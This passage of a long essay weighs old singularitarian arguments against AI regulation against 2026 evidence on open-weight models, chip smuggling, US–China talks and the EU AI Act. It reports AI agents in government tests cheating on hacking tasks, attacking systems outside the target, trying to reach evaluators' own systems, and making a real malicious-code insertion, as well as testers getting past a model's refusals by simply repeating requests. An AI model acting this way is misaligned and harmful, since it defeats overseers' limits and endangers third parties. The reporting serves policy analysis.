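OpenCog's code was also only part of what a working AI would need. Goertzel and Pitt planned for people to teach its game characters by talking to them and by rewarding or correcting what they did, so anyone who copied only the code would have had to repeat the teaching. Goertzel and Pitt did worry that terrorists might develop an open project into something dangerous, but noted that terrorist groups made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public, apparently because few of their members could turn it into working systems. They admitted that nobody could say how much protection this gave.

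The singularitarians were right that governments cannot contain a published algorithm, but they overestimated how close having the algorithm comes to having the AI.

### The trained weights

Weights are much closer to what the singularitarians feared. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training. Some companies keep their weights private, while others publish them for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban every user, update the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers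 got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

The danger depends on how good the published models are. Researchers usually compare an open model with the first closed model (one with private weights) to reach the same score. Edwards and Emberson found that in 2026 the best open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's general index of capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had put the lag at three months in October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older.

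AISI found a longer lag in hacking. It gave models 70 separate tasks, some for novices with technical training and others for experts. It also let them attack simulated networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, so the test does not show what either model could do against a well-protected company.

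The newest figures come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research. The list includes a test of hacking and a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Source | What it measured | Published | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | General capability, another index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
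| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to find a trend in these numbers. AISI thought the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure comes from a different test. The lags also measure how old a closed model was when an open one matched it, so they don't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly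 weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Test scores may also overstate how capable open models are. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores.

Running a downloaded model still takes a computer with enough memory to hold it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would require 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models can run on consumer graphics cards, and Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that such models matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

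Running costs matter little to someone who wants to carry out a single attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to attack a simulated network used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, that cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. A hundred thousand attempts would cost about $4.6 million with GLM-5.2 or $119,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal group could misuse an open model cheaply and in secret. Serving millions of people, or running a large workforce of AI researchers, would take far more hardware and be harder to hide.

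The claim that code cannot be contained is true of model weights only after they are published. Until then, the file is on the developer's machines, and a government with authority over the developer can forbid its release. The leading open models in these tests came from Chinese companies, so an American or British ban on publication would not have stopped their release. A ban would also have drawbacks. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, and *The Next Web* reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

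### The running service

Customers of a closed model cannot copy it, because they never receive the weights. They need only an account and money to pay for its use, while the company supplies the hardware. The company can monitor requests for misuse, block dangerous ones, ban customers, fix weaknesses in its safeguards and withdraw the model. Zimmermann had no such control over PGP once other people had copies.

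Goertzel and Pitt warned against relying on such custody. They argued that a group that keeps a powerful AI to itself may lose control of it to an outside force or to new leaders with worse intentions, and that a member may defect and share what he knows. The danger is real, since a thief who got the weights would escape every control on the service. Rivals can also train their own models on a service's answers, but this produces a new model rather than a copy, and they still have to pay for the training.

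The singularitarian premise that code can be copied and hidden is weakest for a running service, because a government with authority over the company can order it to change the service or shut it down without hunting for copies. In August 2026, the White House had a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models that were among the most capable of their time. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the scheme reportedly did not cover open models. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones in hacking, abilities that officials review in a closed model could later reach the public in a model that nobody can withdraw.

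## Research driven underground or abroad

Singularitarians thought a ban would move AI research beyond the government's reach, to people who were on the whole less careful. Yudkowsky thought that even without a ban, fringe groups and rogue states would be far more likely to take the lead if society or academia came to regard all AI research as irresponsible.

### Why the careless would lead

Yudkowsky expected safety in an unregulated field to come mainly from the brightest researchers, who would have the most advanced projects and be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He argued that under a ban, researchers who obeyed the law would stop, and the lead would pass to people who were willing to break it or lived outside its reach.

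He accepted that an outlaw project might still care about Friendliness, but thought it less likely. He also expected supporters of a ban to make no plans for its failure. If their campaign helped unsafe AI overtake safe AI, he wrote, they would probably not notice, "nor are they likely to care".

Driving research underground or abroad does harm only if a ban removes careful developers faster than careless ones. Yudkowsky conceded that public hostility to AI might instead hamper projects that ignored Friendliness more than those that took it seriously. He thought this was about the best case for such hostility, and that it would fail if campaigners settled on an unworkable theory of safety. A careless company needs investors, customers and staff as much as a careful one does, so a ban would hurt both. The argument about displacement is more convincing for a military laboratory in a country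 that has no ban.

### A ban in invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the argument works. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful developer builds the first AI and 60% if a careless one does. Without a ban, a careless developer has a 30% chance of being first, so the overall risk is:

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%

Now suppose a ban stops most of the careful developers and few of the careless ones, so that the careless share rises to 90%:

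0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60% = 56%

The ban might also stop development entirely. If the probability of this is *p*, the overall risk is (1 − *p*) × 56%, which is below 32% only if *p* exceeds 1 − 32/56, or about 43%. Yudkowsky saw no possible way to stop AI everywhere, so he would have put *p* close to zero. On these figures, the ban would raise the risk from 32% to nearly 56%.

A ban could also delay AI without stopping it. Yudkowsky wrote that giving up a technology makes sense only if a few years' delay is worth letting a state or faction that ignores the ban develop it first. He did not try to estimate the value of that delay. The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much it could matter.

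| Invented case | Risk if a careful developer is first | Risk if a careless developer is first | Careless share under the ban | Risk if the ban fails | Chance of stopping AI needed for the ban to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay changes nothing | 20% | 60% | 90% | 56% | 43% |
| Delay cuts both risks by a quarter | 15% | 45% | 90% | 42% | 24% |
| Delay halves both risks | 10% | 30% | 90% | 28% | None |
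| Delay halves only the careful developer's risk | 10% | 60% | 90% | 55% | 42% |
| Delay makes careless developers more dangerous | 20% | 80% | 90% | 74% | 57% |
| Ban displaces fewer careful developers | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

If the extra years halve both risks, the ban is worthwhile even though it is certain to fail eventually. But if only careful developers learn from the extra time, the delay is almost useless, because they are rarely first under a ban. Delay helps mainly if safety research reaches people who were not looking for it, for instance because a safe design is also the easiest to build. Yudkowsky expected a ban to stop safety research from spreading this way, while the growth of computing power could make a careless developer more dangerous.

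The example leaves out the value of the years themselves. People would live through them even if catastrophe came in the end, though they would also wait longer for the benefits of a safe AI.

### Treaties and rogue states

An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to go. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments would not agree on one in time. They used the term "AGI Sputnik moment" for the point when human-level AGI starts to look like a real prospect, after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the American government into spending heavily on space.

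They argued that countries are slow to reach agreements even about obvious threats such as nuclear weapons and pollution, while a technology advances quickly during a breakthrough. As politicians negotiated, the countries still developing AGI would gain a growing advantage over the others. A ban before the Sputnik moment would also fail, because rival countries would speed up their own work to gain an economic lead.

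Goertzel and Pitt thought an international ban might become feasible if the Sputnik moment proved misleading and severe technical obstacles still lay between it and human-level AGI. Governments might then have time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons. But countries had violated the nuclear treaties, and if they systematically violated an AGI ban, the work would shift from cooperating developed countries to "rogue nations". This would slow AGI somewhat, but Goertzel and Pitt thought it could be far riskier than having no ban.

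In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that governments could easily enforce a restrictive global treaty, which suggests that one might be futile. To show that it would also be harmful, they would have needed to claim that the countries breaking it would be less careful than those keeping it.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis drew on SIAI's work and wanted Friendly AI, but he thought people exaggerated the danger of extinction. He was more concerned with national power. He wrote that computing is so central to military technology that nobody could regulate AI research without "empowering the worst nations on earth".

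In support, he argues that if the United States abandoned AI, rogue nations would have a greater incentive to develop it. He expects a worldwide treaty to meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, citing Iran and North Korea, and says inspectors would have a harder job. A nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas strong AI, his term for a machine with general human abilities, might be reachable by many routes, and researchers could work on it "in a garage".

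McGinnis also rejected Joy's suggestion that scientists and engineers swear an oath not to do such research. He argued that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would not let their scientists keep the oath, and private industry would pay them well to break it. Even a willing scientist would have trouble complying, because nobody can predict which discoveries will eventually lead to strong AI.

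These points count against relinquishment, but McGinnis's claim was about regulation. A rule that American companies must test a model before selling it would not require the United States to give up AI, and it could exempt the military. His argument about incentives is also incomplete, because if the United States stopped, AI would become a more valuable prize for North Korea, but North Korea would not gain any researchers or computers. His version of the displacement argument therefore also depends on AI being cheap enough to build in a garage.

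He proposed that the US government fund Friendly AI the way it funds medical research, with panels of scientists choosing projects that would both advance AI and include safeguards. He noted that this differed somewhat from SIAI's position, which he understood to be that the government should not interfere.

By the end of the period, some people in Yudkowsky's circle no longer treated displacement as an argument against all regulation. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. They agreed that limits in one country might encourage others to go faster, and that one country's refusal to cooperate could lead to catastrophe. They rejected relinquishment because they knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that the world had given up for good.

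Yet they were "generally supportive of regulation". They wrote that countries had successfully regulated many technologies through international agreements, and that an AGI arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. They also questioned how easily anyone could work in secret, since advanced research tends to need large investments that even limited surveillance might detect. Carl Shulman, who had co-written SIAI's 2010 paper, had suggested that machines might one day act as treaty inspectors. A machine could examine everything but report only violations, so a country could admit it without giving away state secrets.

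The survey also cites Hughes, who argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. He still wanted state agencies to regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies, with governments cooperating across borders. These views are consistent, because developers have much less reason to leave if they can continue legally under supervision than if they have to stop.

### Hibbard's replies

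Hibbard had used this difference between a ban and regulation in a message of 26 May 2003, answering the objection that rules would slow the projects that obeyed them and let an unsafe outlaw finish first. He replied that the outlaws would be slowed too, because they would have to hide their large computers, skilled designers and use of networks. He argued that if the government enforced the rules aggressively, major corporations and public agencies would cooperate and put their resources into safe AI. Government inspectors might help the designers more than they hindered them.

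Hibbard thought the government could also spend far more than any outlaw. He imagined a federal project for safe AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. He put the US economy at about $10 trillion a year, the federal budget at $2.3 trillion and the defence budget at $0.4 trillion, and could easily imagine the project having a budget on that scale once the public feared intelligent machines.

In the invented example, careful developers would keep working under Hibbard's policy. If the disadvantages of hiding reduced the careless share from 30% to 10%, the risk would fall from 32% to 24% while AI development continued. This assumes that money and open collaboration speed up progress. If a small group could start a hard takeoff with a few good ideas, a large federal budget would be much less of an advantage.

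Hibbard also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would happen without regulation, and put the probability of unsafe AI in that case at close to 1. On this view, driving research underground or abroad would add little risk, because careless developers would almost certainly build AI first without regulation anyway.

He had fewer answers for countries that did not regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped the world would be more cooperative by the time of the Singularity, because non-democracies were gradually disappearing and democracies were learning to work together. Democracies were also richer, so they might build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one.

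China is the hard case for this reply because it is not a democracy, and by 2026 its companies were only about four months behind the best closed models by Epoch AI's measure. If making an AI safe takes longer than that, the democracies' lead is too short to rely on. But China is also a poor match for the fringe groups and rogue states that Yudkowsky feared.

### Human cloning

Yudkowsky compared AI with human cloning. In 2001, researchers were announcing plans to clone a human being. He thought a strong enough backlash might prevent cloning from becoming common and keep it secretive, expensive and confined to "Third World nations". He was predicting that cloning would move underground or abroad, but on too small a scale to matter much to society.

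Opponents of human cloning seem to have had more success. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned baby, but it never produced evidence. Nobody has verified the birth of a human clone since. Many countries have outlawed the practice, though no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. National laws and the disapproval of other scientists, combined with the difficulty of the procedure, have apparently been enough to prevent it.

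The example of human cloning counts against the idea that banned work always continues somewhere else. Banned work continues only if someone outside the law still wants to do it and can. Few people want a cloned child badly enough to pay for a dangerous procedure, and cloning gives a country no military or economic advantage. People have much stronger reasons to evade a ban on AI.

The cloning precedent also doesn't address Yudkowsky's main reason for treating AI differently, which was that a single success could change everything. Two decades without a verified violation is encouraging, but a ban on AI would have to prevent every violation.

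### Chips that cross the border

American controls on chip exports provide a closer test of whether developers outside a government's reach can get what they need anyway, although the controls do not forbid anyone to develop AI. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It has revised the rules several times since, and in 2025 it allowed some sales it had earlier blocked.

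Some restricted chips do get through. American prosecutors have brought criminal cases against people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China through third countries. Smugglers do not publish their sales, so any total is uncertain, but it is possible to work out how many chips would make a difference. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing needed to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gives a starting point. Nvidia's H100, one of the restricted chips, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the kind of arithmetic commonly used for training. If a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice and trains for 90 days, it needs:

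5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 1,900 chips

That is fewer than 250 servers with eight chips each, which a well-organised smuggling ring could plausibly move. Smuggling therefore does not have to be enormous to supply the chips for one good model, though the calculation does not imply that Moonshot used smuggled chips. A company that wants to stay near the front needs many more chips for experiments, failed runs, larger models and serving its customers.

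More than three years after the first chip controls, Chinese developers are only about four months behind, a much smaller gap than a successful blockade would produce. The gap might have been even smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe that. A shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to find cheaper training methods, as DeepSeek did, and to buy from Chinese chip-makers, which could weaken the controls over time.

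Even so, the restrictions seem to matter to both governments. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute when the American and Chinese presidents met on 19 November 2026. If Chinese companies could easily smuggle all the chips they wanted, their government would have less reason to dispute the rules.

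A fringe group would be in a much weaker position than a Chinese company, which can operate openly at home and buy domestic chips. A group hiding from its own government would have to acquire the 1,900 chips, find people able to use them and conceal a site drawing roughly two megawatts of power. This supports Hibbard's claim that outlaws would be hampered. The evidence that regulation would shift research to a large state is much stronger than the evidence that it would shift research to a lone hacker or a small sect.

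### Whether developers have moved

If regulation drove developers abroad, some should already have left places with AI laws. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters there. They have strong reasons to stay near their staff and investors, and the law does not stop them from training models.

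Moving abroad would also not exempt a developer from some laws. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer that left Paris for Dubai would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. Companies have sometimes kept a product out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld a model that could interpret images, citing uncertainty about European rules. Europeans went without the model, but Meta's research continued where it was.

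In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI valued the Italian market enough to change its product, and it restored the service about a month later after adding privacy information and an age check.

These cases are evidence against the claim that any regulation drives developers away, but they are weak evidence about how developers would respond to a ban. A company may well accept some paperwork to stay in California, but if California banned it from training new models, it would have to move or close that part of its business.

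China also regulates AI, so a developer who moved there would not escape government supervision. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their services produce. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

But the measures apply to services for the public in China and exempt research that a company does not offer to that public. They are mainly designed to control what people read and see. A laboratory could comply with them while training a dangerous model for its own use, the kind of project Yudkowsky and Goertzel worried about.

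### American and Chinese talks

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to cooperate on AI, which Goertzel and Pitt had expected to take too long. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a new dialogue, which would meet by November. "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. At their meeting in Washington that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

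Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the plans on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The singularitarians had expected this competitive motive to defeat a treaty.

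The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

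The talks show that two racing rivals can agree on something. Alerts and shared testing methods could make the careless developer in the invented example less dangerous, whichever country it is in. But none of the announced measures limits what either country's developers may train, so the talks do not show that the two governments could agree on a ban.

The military agreement would also be hard to verify, as McGinnis would have expected. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same from the outside as one that does not. Chips are easier to count, but the United States restricts China's supply without China's consent, and Rediff reported that Bessent intended to continue.

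## Regulators too slow or too ignorant

Yudkowsky opened his case against regulation in *Creating Friendly AI* by saying he did not want Congress to pass even his own text into law. He expected any committee to enforce the guidelines it found most plausible, and he thought those guidelines were wrong.

### Rules that sound safe

Yudkowsky had heard many proposals to make some feature of AI design compulsory. He wrote that their backers, without exception, wanted a feature that was "unbreakable", "nontamperable" or "absolute". He thought such language gives both proposers and listeners a psychological lift, so legislators would favour it. Asimov's laws have the same appeal.

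Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could hold an AI back by force, so he wanted one that could correct its own goals and would treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence that might be mistaken. A legislator who imagined a power-hungry AI would see this freedom as a loophole and outlaw the features that Yudkowsky thought made an AI safe. Developers who understood the mistake would still have to obey the law.

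This argument depends on Yudkowsky's theory of Friendliness. If the theory is wrong, a rule that stops an AI from rewriting its goals might be a sensible precaution. By 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy counted confinement (restricting an AGI's contact with the outside world) among the most promising medium-term measures. They did not think it would be enough in the long run, but a legislator who proposed it would have had some support from people in Yudkowsky's field.

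### What a court can check

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could enforce even a correct theory. He contrasted AI with nanotechnology, for which the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines recommended that a self-copying device store its blueprint in encrypted form, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check that fairly easily and, with more effort, could check whether an AI had certain parts of the design Yudkowsky recommended. But he saw no way to verify that an AI and its programmers still shared a single purpose, or that the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their motives to it.

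He concluded that nobody could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and also let a court verify obedience objectively. He thought the only enforceable rules would be crude ones, such as Asimov's laws.

A law on car brakes is worth having even though it doesn't guarantee that nobody will die on the road. Yudkowsky demanded a guarantee from AI law because he thought a single failure could be final, but for the same reason, a rule that cut the risk of that failure from 20% to 15% would be valuable. His own alternative doesn't guarantee anything either. He preferred informal pressure from people free to judge how well a project was doing. They could use design checklists, test problems and performance measures, which he thought were useful as long as nobody relied on them alone.

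He also objected on ethical grounds, writing that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" is a poor principle for running a society because it breaks down as soon as somebody else says the same.

### When a review board helps

Yudkowsky allowed that a review board might do some good even if it understood Friendliness no better than the average researcher, as long as at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He weighed this benefit against the chaos the board would cause by imposing its ideas on every other project. He expected the members to be distinguished and elderly, and asked why a committee that could not solve AI would be able to solve Friendliness.

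His condition is easier to meet when there are many projects. Suppose a board is more competent than one project in ten. With five leading projects, chosen independently, the chance that at least one is less competent than the board is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty, it is about 88%. Yudkowsky thought humanity was in most danger when many projects were close to success, so a board would be most likely to help then. If one careless success can destroy the world, improving the worst leading project could justify a lot of inconvenience to the others. The board does more harm than good only if it makes good designs less safe, which is what Yudkowsky feared.

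The condition also leaves out the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose a designer misses 10% of serious flaws, and a less able inspector, working independently, misses 40%. Only 4% of the flaws get past both. The benefit shrinks if the two tend to miss the same flaws, and the inspector may also raise false alarms. Even so, a board can help people who know more than it does by testing their designs, though probably not by prescribing them.

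Later proposals mostly asked boards to judge whether research was dangerous and left the design to the researchers. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe several. Yampolskiy had suggested boards like those that approve university experiments on human subjects, with powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. Posner wanted a federal board to review research in dangerous fields and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Wilson proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate or even suspend research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern".

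Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned that rules may fail if developers follow the letter of the law while thinking the danger is exaggerated, and Yudkowsky would have agreed. Sotala and Yampolskiy proposed persuading developers of the danger as well as the government.

### Making an early theory permanent

Yudkowsky expected to improve his theory, and he thought politics would slow that down because once a theory had legal force, people would fight over it with political influence instead of argument.

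Yudkowsky's opponent Hibbard wanted regulators to require AIs to learn from human happiness, which the AIs would recognise from faces, voices and body language. He first proposed this in a 2001 magazine column. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI trained to value smiles would end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey cites a 2012 paper by Hibbard titled "The error in my 2001 VisFiles column". If Congress had adopted his rule in 2003, an agency might have enforced it for nine years before Hibbard felt he had to correct the idea behind it.

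Congress can amend a law, and an agency can revise its rules more easily. The damage from a bad law or rule depends on how long it takes to correct and whether anybody builds a powerful AI in the meantime.

### Hibbard's defence of regulators

Hibbard called the belief that all government employees are stupid "an ignorant prejudice". He pointed out that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project and were employing people who found cures for diseases.

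Hibbard's more important reply put the burden of proof on designers, who would have to satisfy regulators that their designs were safe, "as with any dangerous technology". An inspector would not have to invent a theory of Friendliness or work out an obscure program alone. If one clever designer refused to explain his work, Hibbard expected others just as clever to cooperate. He accepted that AIs would eventually design successors too complicated for any human to inspect, and proposed that independently built safe AIs should then check one another.

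Putting the burden on designers makes the inspector's job much easier, since finding a flaw in an argument takes less skill than constructing one. It also makes the policy stricter than Hibbard seems to have intended. If nobody yet knows how to show that an AI is safe, an honest inspector has to refuse every design, and the regulation becomes a ban, which Hibbard rejected as impossible. A more lenient inspector would have to accept incomplete evidence, which would again raise Yudkowsky's worry about plausible but wrong theories.

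Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky relied on the ability of the brightest researchers instead of regulation. He answered that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He compared the rules he wanted with those that stop companies from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals.

### How competent government testers are

Britain's AISI is a good test of Hibbard's claim about able scientists. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the aim as "building scientific capability inside government". AISI has employed researchers who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.

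Some of AISI's 2026 tests found behaviour that regulators would want to know about. In one set, models had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking, within limits set by AISI. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models broke the limits in some runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They searched the web for answers, got around restrictions on the test environment or attacked systems that were not the target. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people will install.

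AISI has also made mistakes. The Next Web reported that it had accidentally made one test impossible to solve, and that one model responded by trying to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from the open internet. AISI's security team discovered a worse failure on 28 July 2026, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems. The testers had given AI agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the agents could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

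A government body that can't contain the systems it is testing adds to the risk it exists to reduce. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, so a leading developer was no better at containment. AISI detected its own failure and published a technical report. By October it had changed its security and described the work that remained.

AISI's tests suggest that Yudkowsky's condition for a useful review board was too strict. To discover that OpenAI's models broke rules, the testers had to design good tests and run them independently, but they did not have to know more than OpenAI about building models. Yudkowsky thought a board would fail at a much harder task, judging whether an AI much cleverer than its makers would stay Friendly, and no government body has shown that it can do that.

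AISI is also not a regulator. It depends on companies for early access to their models and has no power to stop a release. Its record supports Hibbard's view that governments can hire capable people, but it cannot show whether politicians would follow their advice.

Governments have also supported safety research without committing to one theory. In February 2026, AISI announced the first researchers to receive grants from its Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million from several partners. Alignment is the current name for the problem of making an AI's goals match human intentions. Such funding lets rival theories compete, which Yudkowsky thought political involvement would prevent.

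### Whether there would be time to legislate

In a draft chapter later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) argued that even a competent government could act too late. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy, which he called unworkable, fails if a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

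He thought a majoritarian strategy sometimes works "if you have decades in which to do your work". Its supporters have to build a movement, make it a force in politics and defeat opposing factions, and they also need luck. He warned that history books are misleading about the odds because they mostly record movements that had an impact. Raising $100 million for a research project was hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than changing the politics of the world.

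Yudkowsky wrote that a majoritarian strategy would suit AI if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones. Legislation could then require researchers to publish their Friendliness strategies, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. Some projects would still make mistakes, but most would learn from one another.

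He did not expect those circumstances. He thought that whichever AI first crossed some threshold would probably determine the outcome. In one of his examples, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and can then disable the rival's research. A law would therefore be useless, even if most projects obeyed it, if a project that broke it finished first.

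The threshold that worried him most was the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. He compared an AI in which each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements with one in which it leads to 1.0006. In the slower case, one initial improvement produces a total of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

improvements, and then the process stops. In the faster case it can continue indefinitely. But crossing the threshold does not by itself make the process fast. At 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. If a round lasts one second, that is 19 minutes. If it lasts a day, because the AI has to run experiments, it is more than three years. Legislators would have no time to respond in the first case and some in the second.

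Regulators could also act before a takeoff begins, if they had enough warning. Yudkowsky thought they could not count on getting it, because past technological revolutions had usually come without warning to the people living through them. Hibbard expected years or decades of warning. Governments have had four years to act since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caused widespread alarm, but nobody knows how much time remains before a takeoff.

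### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large legislature can take. The table sets its progress against notable model releases.

| Date | EU AI Act | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 has been available since June 2020 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | OpenAI released ChatGPT a week earlier |
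| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI released GPT-4 in March |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | Google announces Gemini |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI previews its reasoning model o1 in September |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
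| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk duties | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| July 2026 | The delay becomes law | AISI is testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in September |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk duties are due to begin | |

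The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models more than five years after the proposal. The duties on those models took effect 29 months after GPT-4's release, and the enforcement powers followed at 41 months. The high-risk duties, which cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. If the new dates hold, the first high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal.

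The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, which suited a program that screens job applications but worked poorly for a model that can write poetry, code or a job advertisement. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were already negotiating the bill. The delay helped in one way, because a law finished in early 2022 would have predated ChatGPT.

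The Commission said it delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Yudkowsky had argued that it is hard to turn safety into requirements a court can check, and in Europe writing the requirements took longer than passing the law. The heads of more than 40 European companies also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Sotala and Yampolskiy had noted that lobbying by interest groups made the success of regulation uncertain, a problem that faster or cleverer officials would not solve.

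### American laws and a voluntary accord

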